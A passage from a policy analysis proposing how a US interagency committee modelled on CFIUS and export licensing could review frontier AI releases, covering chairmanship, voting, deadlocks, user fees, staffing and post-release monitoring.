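The bureau has nine days to act on an application or refer it to Defense, Energy and State, which then have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. A department that recommends refusal must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. If a department misses the deadline, it counts as having no objection.

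Disagreements go to the Operating Committee. Its chair, a Commerce civil servant, hears the departments and decides alone within 14 days. For a few technologies, such as commercial communications satellites, the committee may decide by majority vote instead. A department that dislikes the decision has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where officials of roughly Assistant Secretary rank decide by majority vote. The next appeal goes to a board of department heads under the Secretary of Commerce, which also votes, and the last goes to the President. The rules allow 90 days for the whole process, not counting certain delays.

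Any one department can therefore take a license to the President, just as it can with a CFIUS case. But it has to act within five days at every stage. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first appeal, and the head of the department must sign the later ones.

Few disputes get that far. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to 2021, described it in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*. She wrote that about 1 percent of applications traditionally reached the committee, and that departments appealed 5 to 10 percent of its decisions. Commerce processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. At Kim's rates, that would mean about 305 disputes and 15 to 30 appeals. The true numbers may be higher, because she reported that new rules on companies such as Huawei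 had brought the committee far more cases.

| | CFIUS | Telecommunications committee | Export licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Treasury | Justice | Commerce |
| Voters | Nine departments and offices | Justice, Defense, Homeland Security | Commerce, Defense, Energy, State |
| If they disagree | No clearance | Majority vote | Chair decides, then majority votes on appeal |
| The President | Decides the case | Receives notice and may step in | Hears the last appeal |

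### Who should take the chair?

The Treasury has both economic and security duties, which gives it a reason to defend harmless deals in CFIUS. An AI overseer would also need a member with both duties, because needless delays keep useful models from hospitals and programmers, and careless releases can help criminals. The Treasury is also skilled at working out who controls an investment fund, but that skill has little bearing on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The mix of duties is worth copying, but another department could supply it.

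Commerce is the closest match because CAISI already tests models there, and the export bureau has led disputes with Defense, Energy and State for three decades. The usual objection is that Commerce promotes the industry it would regulate. The bureau's 2025 annual report lists AI partnership deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among its achievements, alongside its penalties against exporters. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in a report that goals such as export promotion could undermine the bureau's security mission, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform*. The report also called for licensing officials to act less as the "voice of business", according to Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach to Preventing PRC Access*.

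Kim disagrees with that view. She says that Commerce votes to refuse when the harm is clear, whatever the cost to business, and contributes its knowledge of the market in less obvious cases. If a foreign competitor sells the same item, a refusal hurts the American exporter without keeping the item from the buyer. An AI overseer would likewise need someone to ask whether restricting a model would reduce the danger when a rival's model already gives equally dangerous help.

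The bureau's own figures suggest that the President's policy matters more than which department is in charge. It reports that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that the government considers a security risk, and that the bureau granted 16 in the last three quarters of 2025. The bureau published the comparison to praise the current administration, and fewer companies may have applied, but Commerce was in charge throughout. Commerce also barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

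An overseer of frontier AI would face a difficulty that the Treasury doesn't. Hundreds of foreign investors come before CFIUS each year, but Khan counts about five frontier developers. A department that negotiated with the same five companies every few months, and hoped to see them sell abroad, would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with them.

That is a reason to limit what the chair can do alone. In GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), Defense officials identified seven licenses from which Commerce had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed on. Commerce said it had removed conditions from five of them because those conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made or didn't apply to the transaction. Reviewing departments also lacked easy access to Commerce's files. Officials said they had sometimes recommended refusing a license just to start a dispute,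 which would give them the missing information.

A lead department can also stall all the work. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reported that, shortly after the Trump administration took office, the bureau told licensing officers to suspend all processing, and that the pause lasted months. The bureau's 2025 average of 62 days per application is below the 90-day limit, but that average may not count applications still waiting. In 2026 members of both parties introduced a bill to address what the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog* calls a "historic backlog".

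If Commerce chaired an AI overseer, a statute should stop it from changing agreed conditions without the other members' consent. The statute should also give every member the developer's whole file and start the review period when a complete filing arrives, whether or not the chair has accepted it.

The Department of Energy has a weaker claim. Its laboratories would help it test models, but it has less experience with software markets and fewer reasons to argue for releasing them.

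The Justice Department chairs the telecommunications committee, and economic departments have no vote. This can work because the committee only advises the FCC, which makes its own judgment of the public interest. AI has no equivalent of the FCC. If Justice or Defense chaired a body that could block a model outright, and Commerce were only an adviser, no voter would have much reason to defend a release. Congress could have a security committee advise Commerce instead, but Commerce would then be free to ignore the advice.

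A new agency would not have to promote exports and could take on dangers that no department is responsible for. But it would start with no laboratories and few staff with security clearances, and its head would have less influence in a dispute than the Secretary of Defense. Commerce, with limited powers, looks like the better choice until a new agency could do the work.

### Which departments need a vote?

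CFIUS gives some departments a permanent vote and brings in others when a deal concerns their field. This works for investment because most deals have nothing to do with, say, farming. But a single general-purpose model can answer questions about software flaws, viruses, nerve agents and uranium, so the departments that understand those subjects would have work to do on nearly every release.

The export rules assign different dangers to different departments. They send nuclear items mainly to Energy and State, and encryption to Defense and Justice. State chairs the interagency group that reviews chemical and biological exports. State's prominence makes sense when a shipment is going to a foreign buyer, but less sense when the customers are mostly Americans. A similar division of responsibilities for AI might look like this.

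| Danger | Departments with the knowledge | Permanent vote on CFIUS? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Homeland Security, Defense (through the NSA), Justice (through the FBI) | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Health and Human Services, and Agriculture for crops and livestock | No |
| Chemical weapons | Defense, and Energy's laboratories | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy | Yes |
| Loss of control | None, though CAISI comes closest | Commerce votes |

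The gap is in biology, because Health and Human Services has no permanent seat on CFIUS, the telecommunications committee or the export committees. Its officials told GAO in 2018 that they spent relatively little time on CFIUS, which called on them only for the few deals in their field. If an AI overseer worked the same way, Commerce would have to notice a biological danger before inviting the department that knows how to recognize one. Health and Human Services should therefore have a permanent vote. Agriculture could still join case by case, because Health and Human Services could spot a danger to crops or animals and ask Agriculture to join.

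Each extra voting member requires a lot of staff time, though. An official at one CFIUS agency told GAO that about six employees worked on a simple deal and up to 15 on one involving complicated technology. The Trade Representative and the White House science office could probably advise an AI overseer without voting.

The Director of National Intelligence has no vote on CFIUS, which helps keep the threat analysis impartial. CAISI's tests would serve a similar purpose for AI, but CAISI is part of Commerce. If Commerce held the chair, one department would run the tests, set the timetable and cast a vote. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by giving CAISI's results the protection it gave the director's "independent, objective" analysis, and by having them sent to every member at the same time.

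### One model, three dangers

Suppose an American developer wants to release a model to the public in 60 days. The model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs water plants. It can also help a biology student correct mistakes while growing a dangerous virus, and it can answer some questions about processing nuclear material that a search engine can't. Suppose also that Congress has created an AI committee that follows CFIUS's procedures, is chaired by Commerce and has a permanent seat for Health and Human Services.

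The developer submits a draft notice. In 2025, CFIUS took about nine business days in total to comment on a draft and accept the formal notice. At that pace, a full 45-day review would end only a few days before the planned release, even if the developer revised its draft overnight.

The water plants are the most obvious danger, so Commerce names Homeland Security as its only co-lead. Homeland Security proposes giving water utilities early access to a version without the safeguard against hacking requests, so they can find and fix their own flaws. The committee approves because, as written, the condition concerns only hacking. During the negotiation, the developer explains that it would need three weeks to remove that safeguard alone but could switch off all the safeguards in an afternoon. Homeland Security accepts the quicker method. Its cyber specialists don't see this as a material change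 that they have to report to Commerce.

The utilities' version would now help someone grow the virus. Health and Human Services finds out near the end of the review, when it reads the draft agreement. Because it isn't a lead agency, it can't negotiate a better agreement or approach the developer on its own. It can still force an investigation, so the mistake is caught, but the release could be delayed by up to 45 days.

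With Homeland Security, Energy, and Health and Human Services as co-leads, health officials are on the call when the developer suggests switching off all the safeguards, and they refuse. The developer spends three weeks removing only the hacking safeguard and finishes within the review period. Energy's laboratories test the model on classified nuclear questions. They can't show the results to engineers without clearances, so Energy tells the developer which subjects to block and then retests the model. This would require the clearances and data-sharing arrangements that Khan found missing.

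Three specialist co-leads could still miss a weakness in the safeguards they all depend on. One jailbreak might defeat the protections against hacking, viruses and nuclear questions at once. Commerce, with CAISI's help, would have to lead on the safeguards in every case, much as the Treasury co-leads every CFIUS case.

Other CFIUS steps would need changing as well:

- The intelligence director's analysis describes a particular buyer, but a public release has no particular buyer. One standing assessment of who wants to misuse AI, with regular updates, could replace most of the 30-day analysis.
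- CFIUS can reject a notice if the deal changes materially. Developers adjust models constantly, so the rules would have to specify which changes restart the clock. A repair that a co-lead asked for shouldn't.
- The Treasury picks co-leads afresh for each case. An AI overseer could assign each danger to a department permanently, as the export system does with its standing groups, and leave the chair to add others.

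Standard conditions like the telecommunications committee's would also help here. If the members had already agreed on how to give defenders early access, Homeland Security would have had less to improvise.

### Would consensus work?

Because CFIUS decides by consensus, its other members can't outvote the one that knows most about a danger, and an AI overseer would need the same protection. Health and Human Services, for example, might be the only agency that understands why a model's advice on growing a virus matters. But consensus would be harder to maintain on AI than on foreign investment.

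CFIUS clears a deal when no member has an unresolved concern. This rule works because a concern is usually about one buyer and can be addressed with conditions. Any widely available AI model carries some risk of misuse, so a department could honestly object to every release. The overseer would need a threshold for objections, such as whether the model gives a beginner substantially more help than existing tools do. Khan points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating even cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities. Until there are, members will have to rely partly on judgment, and it will be hard to show that a cautious colleague is wrong.

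Timing makes this worse, because if a rival releases an equally capable model during a 90-day dispute, the delay hurts one developer without protecting anyone. Some of the outside experts GAO interviewed in 2018 wanted CFIUS to have more time for complex deals, or to pause the clock while companies answered questions. Others said that businesses preferred a fixed timetable. Very short deadlines also cause problems. McCaul's report criticized the Operating Committee's strict timelines for pushing security agencies aside, according to Baker McKenzie's *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS*. It would help to begin testing before the developer files, much as CFIUS's chair can ask for the threat analysis before accepting a notice.

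Majority voting would be quicker, and some members of Congress want more of it in export licensing. In the Congressional Record's *Review of Interagency Dispute Resolution Process* (2024), Representative Rich McCormick argued that the Commerce chair was overriding the other departments. He said the chair had taken a position that only one other member supported in more than 10 percent of decisions. He also claimed that the chair ignored everyone else 60 percent of the time, but he was misreading a 60 percent increase in decisions made without consensus. Kim, arguing in 2021 against an earlier proposal to change the process, had written that the vast majority of the chair's decisions followed unanimous recommendations. Kim's claim and McCormick's 10 percent figure could both be right, since a chair might follow the departments in most cases and still overrule them in one out of ten.

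The House passed McCormick's bill in 2024, and he introduced it again as the *Export Dispute Resolution Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records a vote of 44 to 0 in its favor. The bill would require majority votes on exports to Russia and countries under an American arms embargo, and the chair would decide if there were no majority.

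Majority voting suits members who understand the same subject. The three members of the telecommunications committee all deal with security, so two of them can sensibly outvote the third. On an AI overseer, five departments that knew little about viruses could outvote the one that understood them. A compromise would let a single department hold up a release only over a danger in its own field, and settle everything else by majority. The Energy Department could then hold up a model over nuclear risks but would have one vote among several on hacking.

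### What should happen in a deadlock?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's June 2026 plans cover a missed deadline and a failed test. Neither settles what happens when the tests are finished but the departments interpret the results differently.

The export control system is a helpful comparison because a department that objects in writing can keep a dispute going, while one that doesn't respond loses its say. The End-User Review Committee decides on changes to the Entity List. Under its rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a proposal without a majority by the deadline automatically moves up a level, so no department can win by stalling.

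An AI overseer could adopt the rule on silence for dangers outside a department's field, but the rule would be risky for dangers within that field. If Health and Human Services hasn't answered a question about a virus by day 30, the most likely reason is that it has too few virologists. The question should then go to the department's Secretary, with a short, fixed extension.

When departments disagree, the default should depend on whether the developer can take the model back. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or tighten its safeguards, so the best default is probably a limited release to vetted customers while more senior officials settle the dispute. The senators' 2024 framework already allowed for licenses of that kind, and OpenAI began with a limited release of GPT-5.6. If the developer wants to publish the model's weights, publication should wait for a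 decision, because nobody can recall the copies.

Under a limited release, vetted customers can leak access, and a department could keep a model restricted indefinitely by refusing to settle. The restriction should therefore expire after a set period unless the department heads vote to renew it. The overseer would also need the power to reopen its review of a model that proved more dangerous than its tests suggested. The telecommunications committee can open a review of an existing license by majority vote, but CFIUS generally can't reopen a deal it has cleared, because clearance gives the deal safe harbor.

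When CFIUS deadlocked over Nippon Steel, the decision went to a President who had already taken a side. The telecommunications order offers a better model for AI. Under it, the department heads' vote takes effect after 15 days unless the President intervenes. A President could still pressure the department heads before they voted. But to change the result afterwards, the President would have to overrule their decision, and Congress could require written reasons for doing so.

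## Would CFIUS's fees, staffing and monitoring suit an overseer of frontier AI?

A department can hold up a release over a danger in its own field only if it employs someone who recognizes the danger. Departments therefore need money and specialists, as well as people to check after the release that the developer keeps its promises. CFIUS's fees, staffing and monitoring suit a body that deals with hundreds of investors a year, whereas an AI overseer would deal with about five developers.

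### What CFIUS's top fee would raise

CFIUS bases its fees on the value of a deal, but a model release has no price. The nearest substitute is the cost of training, which is a poor one because the overseer would have to rely on the developer's own figure, and because a cheap change to an existing model can add a dangerous ability. The simplest way to copy CFIUS would be to charge its top fee, $300,000, for every release.

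Suppose that five developers each release a new model every three months. Twenty releases would raise $6 million a year. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal year 2026, a figure that House members (2026) cited in a letter asking for full funding of federal AI testing. The fees would cover 60 percent of that. They would cover only 22 percent of the $27 million that NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests for the center. (A June presentation by two NIST officials, Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, puts the request at $28 million.)

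The request also gives a rough idea of what testing costs. With $27 million, NIST expected to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029. If the budget stayed the same, each report would cost $2.3 million to $3.4 million, and reports on 20 releases $45 million to $68 million. A single test probably costs less, because the center's money also pays for research and studies of Chinese models. But even a $1 million test would cost more than three times the fee.

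Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill would put CAISI into law, said the center probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The House Science Committee advanced his bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Britain's equivalent has a budget about eight times CAISI's $10 million, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The table shows what developers would pay if fees covered each of these budgets in full.

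| Yearly budget | Fee per release, with 20 releases | Yearly fee per developer, with five developers |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (CAISI in 2026) | $500,000 | $2 million |
| $27 million (NIST's request for 2027) | $1.35 million | $5.4 million |
| $80 million (roughly the British budget) | $4 million | $16 million |
| $100 million (Obernolte's estimate) | $5 million | $20 million |

A company that spends billions of dollars on computing could easily pay any of these fees. Deciding whether to charge them per release or per year is harder, and two other regulators show how each approach works.

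### Yearly fees on nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, has to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. Its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) shows the calculation. Congress gave the agency $971.5 million. The NRC subtracted $152.6 million for work that Congress lets taxpayers pay for, including some homeland security activities and the discounts it gives small companies. After minor billing adjustments, it had to collect $818.8 million.

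About $188 million of that comes from hourly charges for work on a particular company's behalf, such as reviewing an application or inspecting a plant. The rate is $337 an hour, and less than half of it pays the salaries of the people doing the work. The rest covers support staff and overhead.

Yearly fees supply the other $631 million. The NRC works out how much of its budget each type of license holder accounts for and divides that amount among the holders of that type. License holders for the 95 operating power reactors owe $527.6 million, or $5.554 million per reactor. Some medical users of radioactive material owe $23,300 each.

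The Palisades plant's return raised the number of operating reactors from 94 to 95. Without it, each of the others would have owed about $59,000 more. Similarly, the hourly rate rose by 6 percent in 2026, mainly because the agency expected to lose about 121 full-time-equivalent staff, many of them through resignations, and had to spread its overhead across fewer hours.

Applicants dislike paying by the hour because a slow reviewer costs them more. In 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cap what it charges for a review, and the caps took effect in August 2026. Congress has also set a lower rate of $154 an hour for companies that want to build advanced reactors.

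These rates allow a second estimate of what a model review might cost. Ten people working full time for six weeks would put in 2,400 hours, which at $337 an hour comes to about $809,000 before any spending on computing. That is well below the figure for a published CAISI report but 2.7 times CFIUS's top fee.

### Application fees on new drugs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies fees since 1992. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists the current rates. In fiscal year 2027, a company pays $4,600,753 to apply for approval of a new drug if the application requires clinical data, and half that if it doesn't. After approval, the company also pays $416,857 a year for each version of the drug it sells, up to five versions per application. The FDA can waive the application fee the first time a small company applies, and most drugs for rare diseases are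 exempt.

The FDA sets its fee rates based on the revenue it is supposed to raise and the number of applications it expects. *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, puts the starting revenue figure for fiscal 2027 at $1.515 billion, almost 6 percent more than the year before. Congress has to renew the program every five years, and the current version expires in September 2027. Each renewal comes with goals for how quickly the FDA should finish its reviews.

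The FDA's drug reviews got faster after it began charging companies fees. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade group, says that in the late 1980s the median review took 29 months and more than 70 percent of new medicines reached patients overseas before Americans. *FDA User Fees* (2023), which draws on published research and comes from the Department of Health and Human Services' policy office (ASPE), also credits the fees with shorter reviews. The government's finding carries more weight, because the companies that pay the fees also fund BIO. Neither source shows whether it mattered that the money came from companies. The fees paid for more reviewers and came with deadlines, but a taxpayer-funded FDA could have had both.

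The evidence on capture is thinner. Fees supplied 66 percent of the FDA's human drugs budget in 2022 and 69 percent of its budget for small-molecule drugs in 2024, according to *Yale experts urge reforming* (Hayes, 2025). The American Action Forum's *Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement* mentions two lasting worries, that industry funding looks bad and that deadlines may cut short the careful thinking at the end of a review. The Yale health policy experts in Hayes's article wanted to reform the fees, not gut them, to restore public trust. Capture is hard to prove or rule out because nobody can observe which drugs the FDA would have refused if taxpayers had paid for every review.

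Companies' fees also didn't protect the FDA's staff from cuts. In 2025 the Trump administration cut 3,500 FDA posts, nearly a fifth of the workforce, while fees were paying for about 70 percent of drug review, according to ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). The yearly fees aren't due until Congress passes a spending law that provides for them. An AI overseer funded this way would be as exposed to a government shutdown as CFIUS is.

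### What changes when there are five payers

One drug application brings in about 0.3 percent of the FDA's starting figure, and one reactor's yearly fee is less than 1 percent of what the NRC collects, although some utilities own several reactors. If five AI developers split the overseer's fees equally, each would pay 20 percent. If one of them stopped training frontier models, the other four would each have to pay $6.75 million instead of $5.4 million to maintain a $27 million budget. A developer that pays a fifth of its regulator's costs can also reasonably ask to be heard on how the regulator spends the money.

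The nuclear fee system fits better than the FDA's. A yearly fee gives a developer no reason to call a new model an update to avoid a charge, or to hold back small releases and combine them into a large one. It also pays for checking a model after its release, when no application is in progress. Revenue from application fees like the FDA's would rise and fall with five companies' release schedules, though there might still be a lot of monitoring to do in a year with few releases.

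The drug program's cycle of renewals would be the worst part to copy, because it would let five AI companies bargain every five years over the speed of their own reviews, with the regulator's budget at stake. Congress could instead write the deadlines into law. The requirement that the FDA tell Congress each year how it used the fees is easier to recommend.

The CFIUS Fund's protection against a shortfall in fees would help an AI overseer more than it helps CFIUS. If general revenue covered the overseer's shortfalls too, the departure of one developer would cost taxpayers $5.4 million but wouldn't force the overseer to dismiss a fifth of its staff, so a developer that threatened to leave would have less leverage.

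Charging every developer an equal share would be unfair to a small company that trains one large model. Congress could set several classes of fee, as the NRC does, perhaps based on revenue. It could also have taxpayers fund work that no American developer makes necessary, such as CAISI's analysis of Chinese models.

There is a reasonable case for charging no fee, since $27 million is small by federal standards and safety testing benefits everyone. But CAISI has depended entirely on taxpayers so far, and it has received $10 million while many people in government wanted it to have more. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told the House in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). OpenAI has also asked for CAISI to have more resources. A fee would make it easier for Congress to agree to an increase.

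### Hiring engineers on a government salary

CFIUS can rely on a core team at the Treasury and specialists in other departments because those departments already employed people who understood reactors, ports and missiles. No department has a comparable supply of engineers who know how to test a frontier model's safeguards.

NIST's request would add 34 posts, 29 of them for technical specialists such as evaluation scientists and experts in offensive hacking. NIST already had 93 AI posts, but these cover all of its AI work, so CAISI's own staff is smaller. Nineteen of the new specialists would earn $143,913 a year and ten would earn $169,279, with no general pay raise in 2027. Leading developers can pay experienced engineers several times as much.

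NIST allowed only $3.7 million of a $16 million increase for the new staff's first-year salaries. Paying all 29 specialists $500,000 each would cost $14.5 million, nearly the whole increase but only about 15 percent of the budget that Obernolte has in mind. So with fees from industry, the overseer could probably afford competitive salaries, but Congress would still need to exempt it from the usual pay scales. FIRRMA's hiring provision lets CFIUS's members appoint people faster but doesn't let them pay more.

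Besides offering low pay, the center has been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. By November the center still had no permanent leader. It had also lost staff and stopped publishing its research, and the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. An engineer willing to accept lower pay for the mission might reasonably wonder whether the mission will last a year. A statute that fixed the center's duties and gave its director a set term might help recruitment as much as higher pay would.

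While engineers from industry wait for security clearances, the overseer could have them look for jailbreaks or check whether a safeguard still works after a software update, since neither task requires reading anything secret. The Department of Energy's laboratories, whose weapons specialists already work with classified data, could handle the nuclear questions.

Given that division, borrowing still seems to make sense for specialists such as virologists. A virologist who spends most of the year in a government laboratory stays current, and an AI overseer might need that person for a few weeks per model. But the virologist, like Energy's specialists on CFIUS cases, has another job to do. Borrowed staff also depend on their own department's budget. The 3,500 FDA posts cut in 2025 belonged to Health and Human Services, the department that an AI overseer would ask for biologists.

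Hiring from industry creates conflicts of interest, because most qualified engineers will have worked for one of the five developers and may hope to return. If 20 of the 29 specialists came from the five developers in equal numbers, and each had to stay out of a former employer's cases, four people would sit out every review, which the team could manage. A team of ten with the same mix would lose one or two, possibly including the only person who understood a particular kind of test.

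### Agreements for models that keep changing

CFIUS mitigation agreements typically have no end date. That can work for a promise to keep a factory open, which means the same thing in ten years, but a promise about an AI model's safeguards may be out of date within months. If the overseer signed a separate agreement for each of 20 releases a year, it would have 60 after three years unless it ended some. CFIUS has difficulty ending old agreements, which suggests that many of the overseer's would stay in force.

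One standing agreement with each developer would be easier to manage. It could cover the duties that apply to every model, such as protecting the weights and reporting serious misuse, and include a short schedule of conditions for each model, which would expire when the developer withdrew that model. The developer would have to tell the overseer before weakening a safeguard or giving a new group of customers access to a version without one, but not before making minor updates.

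Officials could also use a standing agreement to add demands, the danger that Loesel sees in any approval requirement. CFIUS's written risk analysis is a useful defense against this. If every condition had to address a danger named in the statute, an official who disliked a model's political answers would have no basis for demanding different ones.

An overseer of frontier AI would need to fill two gaps in CFIUS's enforcement from the start. CFIUS's maximum fine for breaking a mitigation agreement depends partly on the value of the deal, so Congress would have to choose another measure for AI, such as a share of the developer's revenue. The overseer's members would also need an agreed procedure for penalties, which GAO found that CFIUS lacked. Without one, a dangerous model could reach millions of users while the members were still deciding who had to approve a fine.

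### Monitors on the company's payroll

Company-paid monitors have strong practical advantages for overseeing AI. A private firm can offer engineers terms the government can't, and it can watch a developer continuously. The White House's agreement with six developers already relies on outside auditors.

Monitors would have more reason to avoid offending a frontier AI developer than a company overseen by CFIUS, because they would have only five developers to work for. A monitor who offended one would lose a fifth of its possible clients, and the other four would probably hear about it. CFIUS bars monitors from owing fiduciary duties to the company and can veto the company's nominees, but these safeguards don't remove a monitor's wish for repeat business.

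Developers could pay for inspections without choosing the inspectors. The NRC sends its own inspectors and bills the company for their time. By its figures, an employee works 1,481 productive hours a year, which at $337 an hour comes to about $499,000. Two full-time inspectors at each of five developers would cost about $5 million a year. The government would have to hire ten more engineers, so at first the overseer might have to choose private firms itself, pay them out of the yearly fee and move them between developers every couple of years.

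### Security officers and site visits

Under CFIUS, a security officer's job is often to keep a foreign owner away from certain files or systems, and colleagues at the American business may welcome the help. At an AI developer, the danger would come from the company's own main product. The officer might have to delay a release that colleagues, many of them shareholders, had worked on for months.

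The position would, however, work much as it does now for protecting model weights. Nobody at the company wants the weights stolen, and an officer who knows the staff can notice an odd request for access sooner than an inspector can. I am less confident about giving the same officer a say over releases, even one who reports directly to the overseer.

The overseer might hardly need site visits for models already on sale, because its engineers could test the public version remotely at any time, without warning, and compare the results with those from the original review. CFIUS can't monitor companies this way, because it can't examine a company's data security by using the company's product.

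Visits would let an overseer check what customers can't see: who has copied the weights, which internal models the developer already uses for its own research, and whether staff switched off a safeguard for a favored client. Visiting each of five developers monthly would be demanding but possible, at 60 visits a year, 50% more than CFIUS's agencies made in 2025. Those agencies agree on an agenda beforehand, but an AI overseer should be able to arrive unannounced, because someone can change a setting or delete a file in the time it takes to schedule a meeting.

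### Who would watch whom

If three departments separately monitored a model's shared safeguards, they would ask the developer for the same records. Commerce, through CAISI, could instead lead on those safeguards before and after a release. Homeland Security, Energy, and Health and Human Services would each check the dangers in their own field and could demand a new test.

This would rely heavily on CAISI, which would be looking for faults in models that its own tests had helped to clear. CAISI's independence is already in doubt. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A month later two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White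 House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the center more attention and money.

Both could turn out to be right, but a better-funded center would still monitor models poorly if its findings went to one office first. It would be safer to send each result to every member department on the day the engineers finish it. Then, if the White House wanted a model to stay on the market, an official at Health and Human Services who had seen the failed virus test could still ask for a new review.
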